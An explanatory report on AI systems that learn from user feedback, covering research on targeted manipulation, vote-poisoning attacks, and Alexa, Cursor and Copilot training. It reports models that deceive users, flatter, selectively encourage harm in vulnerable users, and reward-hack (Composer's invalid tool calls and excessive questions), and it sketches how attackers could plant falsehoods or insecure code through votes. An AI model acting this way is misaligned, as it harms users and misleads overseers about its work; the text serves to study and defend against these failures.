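OpenAI noticed the April update's flattery within days because so many people encountered it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already described a fault that is much harder to notice, because the model shows it only to users who reward it.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' own summary, the simulated users rated replies on a 10-point scale. The researchers treated especially good ratings as a thumbs-up and especially bad ones as a thumbs-down. They trained the model to produce more thumbs-up replies and fewer thumbs-down ones, then repeated the process with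 the new version. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chats | Support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | No mention of the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice about a risky action | The user going ahead and having a good experience | To leave out the risks |
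| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In this first experiment, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, and the model learned it within a few rounds.

To make the therapy setting more realistic, the researchers then let only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to give sound advice to most people and harmful encouragement to the 2%. It identified the 2% from background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect also appeared when the descriptions no longer revealed who was gullible.

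Suppose that two users in 100 are vulnerable and approve only of encouragement, while the other 98 approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns approval from 98%, and adapting to each group earns it from 100%. Adapting raises average approval by only two percentage points, but it raises the vulnerable users' approval from zero to 100%, so training strongly favors changing the replies to them. The same adaptation lets a chatbot give terse replies to one user and long ones to another.

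Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem, because the model trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored the same as the original. An A/B test might miss it too, since overall approval would rise slightly.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved benchmark scores, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to catch than lying because each question sounds reasonable on its own.

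The study's main weakness is that no real person rated anything. The researchers concede that their setup for advice about risky actions was unrealistic, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The models were also small, although the same behaviour emerged in a model with 27 billion parameters. Still, the argument assumes only that a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. The thumbs-up rates in *Who's in Charge?* make that assumption plausible, but they do not show that any deployed chatbot has learned to single out such users.

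### False claims planted by one user's votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied deliberate abuse of the thumbs buttons. Their attacker was an ordinary user who could write prompts and vote on the replies, but couldn't edit the replies or the training data. The attacker got the model to state a chosen falsehood in some of its replies and upvoted those replies. The researchers then trained the model on these votes together with ordinary feedback and asked it about the subject in a new conversation.

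In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. Asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an imaginary animal, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and up to 65% afterwards. For invented financial news, its rate of false choices rose from 34% to about 81%. The attack also made the model write code with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the attack.

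In this experiment, honest votes diluted the malicious ones only slightly. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the attacker's votes all supporting the same claim, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them. If they are right, obscure subjects are the most vulnerable, much as films with few ratings were the easiest to promote.

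The attack was less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. For the imaginary animal and the financial news, the model kept giving its original answers with training sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% came from the attacker. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Training on pairs of replies instead also reduced the effect. Hillel and colleagues call the results of this method comparable, but report figures of only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open questions.

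The attack should be harder against a commercial pipeline. The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters directly on votes, whereas OpenAI combines thumbs with several other rewards, any of which might penalise a false claim. A company may also limit how many votes it uses from one account, remove near-identical conversations, or check factual claims before training. And it may have many millions of ordinary votes, far more than the 10,000 in the dilution test. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate companies' private safeguards. Their experiment shows that votes alone can change what a model asserts, but not that anyone has done this to ChatGPT.

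### Related attacks and defences

*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review, lists feedback poisoning through users' ratings among the security risks for applications built on language models.

*DPOison-VL* (October 2026) offers indirect support for the finding that such changes last. It corrupted 8% of the preference data used to train models that answer questions about images. On two of its three tasks, the attack was already effective after two passes through the training data and remained so through the fifth. This suggests that developers can't count on further training with the same data to remove an attack's effects, though the paper did not replicate the voting experiment.

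The simplest defence against a single malicious voter is to limit how many votes count from each account. If a company used at most five votes per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply the 200 malicious examples in the main experiment by Hillel and colleagues. This would make the attack harder but still possible, since an attacker can create fake accounts.

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence for systems that learn by rewriting their own prompts in response to scored feedback. Fake scores raised the success rate of harmful requests by 23 percentage points. Highlighting, a lightweight change to how the system presents the feedback, cut that increase to 7 points without making the system less useful. The method would not transfer directly to ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, because it works on systems that receive feedback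 as text, and ChatGPT's training converts clicks into numbers.

None of these measures would have stopped the flattery of April 2025, which came from honest votes. Han and colleagues suggest a more promising approach to that problem, though they did not test it. Instead of adding approval to the other rewards, a company could count it only for replies that first reach a minimum helpfulness score on the primary signal. If the minimum were 0.7 in the business plan example, the flattering reply, which scores 0.5, would fail however much users liked it. Approval would then affect only the choice between replies that are already good enough, such as a frank reply in a kind tone and one in a cold tone. This works only if the primary signal gives flattery low scores.

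A company could also stop using thumbs and let AI judges provide all the rewards, but it would lose information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared a model's revisions of its replies when it had users' feedback and when it didn't. The revisions made with feedback fixed more of the original problems, but an AI judge tended to prefer the ones made without it.

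## Alexa and Cursor: learning from users' corrections

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and the code editor Cursor both learn from what users do after a response, such as rephrasing a request or rewriting a piece of code. These corrections often show what the user wanted, while a thumbs-down shows only that the response disappointed them.

### How Alexa learned to rewrite requests

When Alexa misheard the band name Imagine Dragons as "maj and dragons", it replied that it couldn't find the artist. Some customers gave up, some asked for different music, and others repeated the request more clearly. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon used the successful rephrasings to correct the same error for everyone else.

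The repair happens after Alexa turns speech into text and before it works out what the text means. A program looks up the text in a table of rewrites and, if it finds an entry, passes on the rewrite instead. It doesn't ask the customer to confirm, because the researchers thought that would annoy the customer further. The rest of Alexa stays the same, so staff can undo a bad rewrite by deleting one entry.

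Another program builds the table from three months of anonymised logs, covering millions of customers. It splits the logs into sessions, in which each request follows the last within 45 seconds, and groups requests that Alexa interprets the same way. It counts a session as a failure if the customer interrupts with something like "stop", or leaves after Alexa could not carry out the request, and counts every other session as a success. It therefore treats customers who go quiet as satisfied, although people can go quiet for other reasons, as Cobot's users may have done out of boredom.

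The sessions together form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current step. For a failing request s, the program gives every possible rewrite t a score:

score(t) = N(s,t) × P(success | t)

N(s,t) is the average number of times a session starting with s reaches t, and P(success | t) is the chance that the session ends successfully right after t. The score is therefore the share of sessions starting with s that succeed with t as their last request. The program picks the rewrite with the highest score, or leaves the request unchanged if the original scores highest.

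Suppose the logs give these probabilities:

| Request | What happens next |
|---|---|
| "Play maj and dragons" | 50% ask for Imagine Dragons, 20% repeat the request, 10% ask for pop music, 20% give up |
| "Play imagine dragons" | 90% success, 10% failure |
| "Play pop music" | 95% success, 5% failure |

Because some people repeat themselves, an average session contains the failing request 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times. The session reaches "play imagine dragons" 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 times, which gives that rewrite a score of 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.56. "Play pop music" scores 1.25 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.12, and the original request scores 0. Alexa then plays Imagine Dragons for everyone it mishears in this way.

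The same arithmetic can produce a wrong rewrite, because the chain treats settling for something else the same way as correcting a request. If only 10% of people had rephrased the request and 50% had settled for pop music, pop music would have scored 0.59 and the band 0.11. Alexa would then have played pop music to people who had asked for a particular band. Ponnusamy and colleagues found real errors of this kind, such as a rewrite that turned "play swaggy playlist" into "shuffle my songs".

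### Live results

Before the launch, the researchers had 5,679 rewrites checked and estimated that 93.4% were accurate. A neural network trained on pairs of failed requests and successful rephrasings was 55.2% accurate on the same requests. Unlike the chain, the network did not account for how often people made each correction, and it could not identify requests that needed no rewriting.

In a live A/B test lasting more than two weeks, rewriting reduced the rate of failed requests by over 30%. Three months after the launch, rewrites that did significantly better than the original request outnumbered those that did significantly worse by 11.8 to 1. This ratio counts each rewrite once, however many people it affected. Failed requests were detected by a machine learning model, which may have missed customers who put up with the wrong song without complaining.

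A rewrite enters the table only if it has evidence from a minimum number of customers, which the paper does not specify. The system also blocks rewrites that fail more often than the original. It updates the table every day, and if two rewrites conflict, it uses the newer one.

*Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, a later paper from the Alexa team (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022), describes a problem that successful corrections create. Once Alexa fixes "maj and dragons" automatically, customers have no reason to rephrase it, so the new logs contain less evidence for the fix. The researchers report that such effects cause errors to build up over time. Their improved model accounts for existing rewrites and adapts faster when many customers' preferences change.

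### One table for every household

All customers share the same table, so the most successful correction for a phrase is applied to everyone who says it. One rewrite the researchers rated as good turns "play a. b. c." into "play the alphabet song". That suits families with small children, but other customers may want the Jackson 5 song "ABC".

Suppose Alexa originally played the Jackson 5, but 80% of the people who made the request wanted the alphabet song. The rewrite cuts the failure rate from 80% to 20%, so it easily passes the comparison with the original. The 20% who wanted the Jackson 5 now get the alphabet song instead. They can add the band's name to their request, but first they have to work out why Alexa has changed.

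People in the same household can also want different things. The program identifies a session by account and device, not by voice, so if a child asks for a song and a parent asks for another 20 seconds later, the log looks as if one person changed their mind. The minimum number of customers should prevent most of these false corrections from becoming rewrites.

### Cursor's Tab model and the value of silence

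Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. According to the company's own figures from 2025, cited in *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), the model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one.

A bad suggestion interrupts the programmer, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

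0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's average reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance averages −0.15, so showing nothing is better. Rewards of 0.5 for acceptance and −0.5 for rejection would raise the threshold to 50%. If rejections carried no penalty, the model would get the most reward by making a suggestion at every opportunity.

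Another way to reduce interruptions is to filter the suggestion model's output. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) describes one model that decides when to request a suggestion and another that can hide bad ones. Cursor instead trained the suggestion model itself, using a policy-gradient algorithm like Cobot's. Cursor updated the model so often because such algorithms need reactions to the current version's suggestions. Reactions to an older version soon become a poor guide to how the new one should change.

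According to Behdin and colleagues, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers had previously accepted 25 out of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 out of 79, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to about 54. The benefit seems to have come mainly from fewer interruptions, since the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed.

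### When acceptance is a poor measure

GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally designed its coding assistant, Copilot, to achieve the highest possible acceptance rate, a goal that can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Programmers readily accept a closing bracket, for example, but it saves them very little work. GitHub therefore began to measure how many characters programmers accepted and kept.

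Rejection is even harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an independent attempt to reproduce Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who stops for longer than that to read the suggestion carefully or answer the phone would therefore give negative feedback.

Rejections can also depend on how the editor displays suggestions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports an experiment in which the editor stopped showing people suggestions they had already ignored. Dismissals per user fell by 22% with no change to the model. A company that used dismissals as a reward signal without noticing this would penalise the model for a fault in the editor.

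### How Composer gained reward without helping

In March 2026, Cursor described how it had extended its approach to Composer, a coding agent that can read files, run commands and edit a project. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each training cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from people using the current version, turns their responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's parameters. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

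The company collects a batch of data before it releases each update, so what it calls "real-time" learning is batch learning at a nearly live pace.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which its edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses were 10.3% faster. The post gives no margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller changes are.

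Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, which Composer has to issue in the right format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid bad rewards by issuing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples.

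Composer's other trick was to ask a clarifying question instead of writing risky code. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so asking let it avoid a penalty. This trick was harder to recognise because a good agent also asks questions when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and its rate of editing fell sharply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, though the post does not explain how.

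Both problems resemble the reward rule for Tab, in which making no suggestion earns zero and is better than making one that will probably fail. That rule makes sense for optional suggestions but much less sense for an agent that someone has asked to fix a bug.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this behaviour, called reward hacking, is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users object, so each hack serves as a bug report. This is partly convincing, but the excessive questions were exposed by monitoring rather than complaints, and the post does not say how staff discovered the broken calls. Users may also like the behaviour that a faulty reward encourages, as they did with ChatGPT's flattery.

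Companies can run into the same problem without learning directly from users. GitHub reports that an early version of its reinforcement learning favoured longer completions, and the model padded its code with comments. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments.

### Programmers who want different things

A coding model can settle some disagreements between users by reading the code around the cursor. If a project uses short functions and few comments, the model can follow that style without knowing anything else about the programmer. But it can learn little from the code about how often someone wants to see suggestions.

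Suppose half of all requests come from eager programmers, who accept 40% of a certain kind of suggestion, and half from reluctant ones, who accept 10%. The average acceptance rate is 25%, so under the reward rule the model gains nothing by showing these suggestions. If eager programmers make 80% of the requests, the average rises to 34%, and the model learns to show them to everybody. Reluctant programmers then get nine unwanted suggestions for every useful one.

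Copilot's evaluation limits the influence of heavy users. The team calculates most results for each person, then averages across people. It counts at most 35,000 characters per person when measuring how much accepted code people keep. Jackson and colleagues do not mention a similar limit in Composer's training, so people who use it all day may have much more influence than occasional users.

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. This could help if one company's programmers share habits that are unusual elsewhere. However, Jackson and colleagues say that the training signal is noisy and needs large batches of data, which a small company may not produce. A few careless or hostile employees would also have more influence over a model trained on 50 people's feedback than over one trained on everyone's.

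### Whether a correction is harder to fake than a vote

To plant a false rewrite in Alexa, an attacker has to make the failing request, follow it with the desired one within 45 seconds, and let the result play. In the Imagine Dragons example, 45 of every 100 failing requests led to a successful request for the band. If the table were based on only 100 such requests, about 50 fake sessions could make another song score higher. The attacker would also need enough accounts to meet the minimum number of customers. They would have to outweigh far more honest corrections for a common mistake, but perhaps not for a rare one.

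Honest customers could then undo the attack, because people who got the wrong song would say "stop" and the rewrite's failure rate would rise. This protection is weakest if the original request almost always failed, because even a poor rewrite can fail less often. Ponnusamy and colleagues do not report any test with deliberate attackers.

Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion is as easy as clicking thumbs-up. Requiring the accepted code to stay in the project slows down a person who is faking feedback, but a script could accept suggestions in a throwaway project and leave them there. An attacker could adapt the method of Hillel and colleagues by writing files that lead the model to suggest insecure code, then repeatedly accepting it.

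Cursor's scale offers some protection, since an attacker would have to send 4 million requests a day to make up even 1% of Tab's traffic. But honest votes did little to dilute the attack by Hillel and colleagues, so an attacker might need a much smaller share, particularly when targeting an obscure programming library that few honest users work with.

Written corrections have a similar weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues train a model on users' complaints, and they acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish benign from hostile feedback. They suggest giving the model principles for interpreting what users say, and they call for companies to be transparent and get users' consent when collecting such data.

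A correction is therefore harder to fake only if faking it takes more effort than a click, or if other users' reactions can reverse it. Alexa's rewrites meet both conditions to some extent, but accepting a single code suggestion takes no more effort than a click, and other users' reactions can't reverse it.

### How common live learning is

Behdin and colleagues say that most reinforcement learning systems stop learning once they are deployed, and argue that more of them should continue. Their examples include the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began using live feedback to update how it matched drivers with passengers. They report that this brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. They also argue that fixed systems carry risks because the world changes.

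*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) found few well-documented uses of reinforcement learning outside games, robotics and language-model training. Almost all came from a handful of very large technology companies. They typically improved on existing systems by between a fraction of a percent and a few percent, much as Composer did. Companies may keep other deployments secret, so the true number could be higher.

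Agents that learn after release often do so by updating their memories or skills rather than their parameters, according to *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Tan, Li and colleagues also tested a way to train the model itself when the user judges only one attempt at each task. The agent makes further attempts in copies of the saved workspace and uses the user's feedback to help score them. A submission without a valid file gets zero reward, which stops the agent from avoiding a bad score with invalid output, as Composer did with broken tool calls. The users in these tests were simulated.

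The usual safeguards limit what a learning system controls and how quickly a bad version can spread. Rawat lists narrow tasks, staged live tests, monitoring, and an older system that can take over. Behdin and colleagues also recommend monitoring and fallbacks, and RLinf suggests starting with users who have opted in.

Copilot's developers are more cautious than Cursor's. An AI grader provides the rewards during training, and the team uses people's reactions mainly to choose between finished versions. Candidates must pass a small set of critical cases, larger benchmarks and internal testing before an A/B test that lasts 5 to 14 days. Cursor could release 24 versions of Composer in five days, so it can correct a mistake quickly but has much less time to notice problems that emerge only after days of use.

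Some companies may be doing a form of reinforcement learning without intending to. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained models on the outputs of earlier versions, keeping only those that passed a simulation of user selection. The models became much better at planning. They showed mathematically that this process amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody has written down, and they consider this a safety concern. Cursor's staff could repair Composer's reward because they had a formula to inspect, but a company that simply trains its next model on the code people kept has none.
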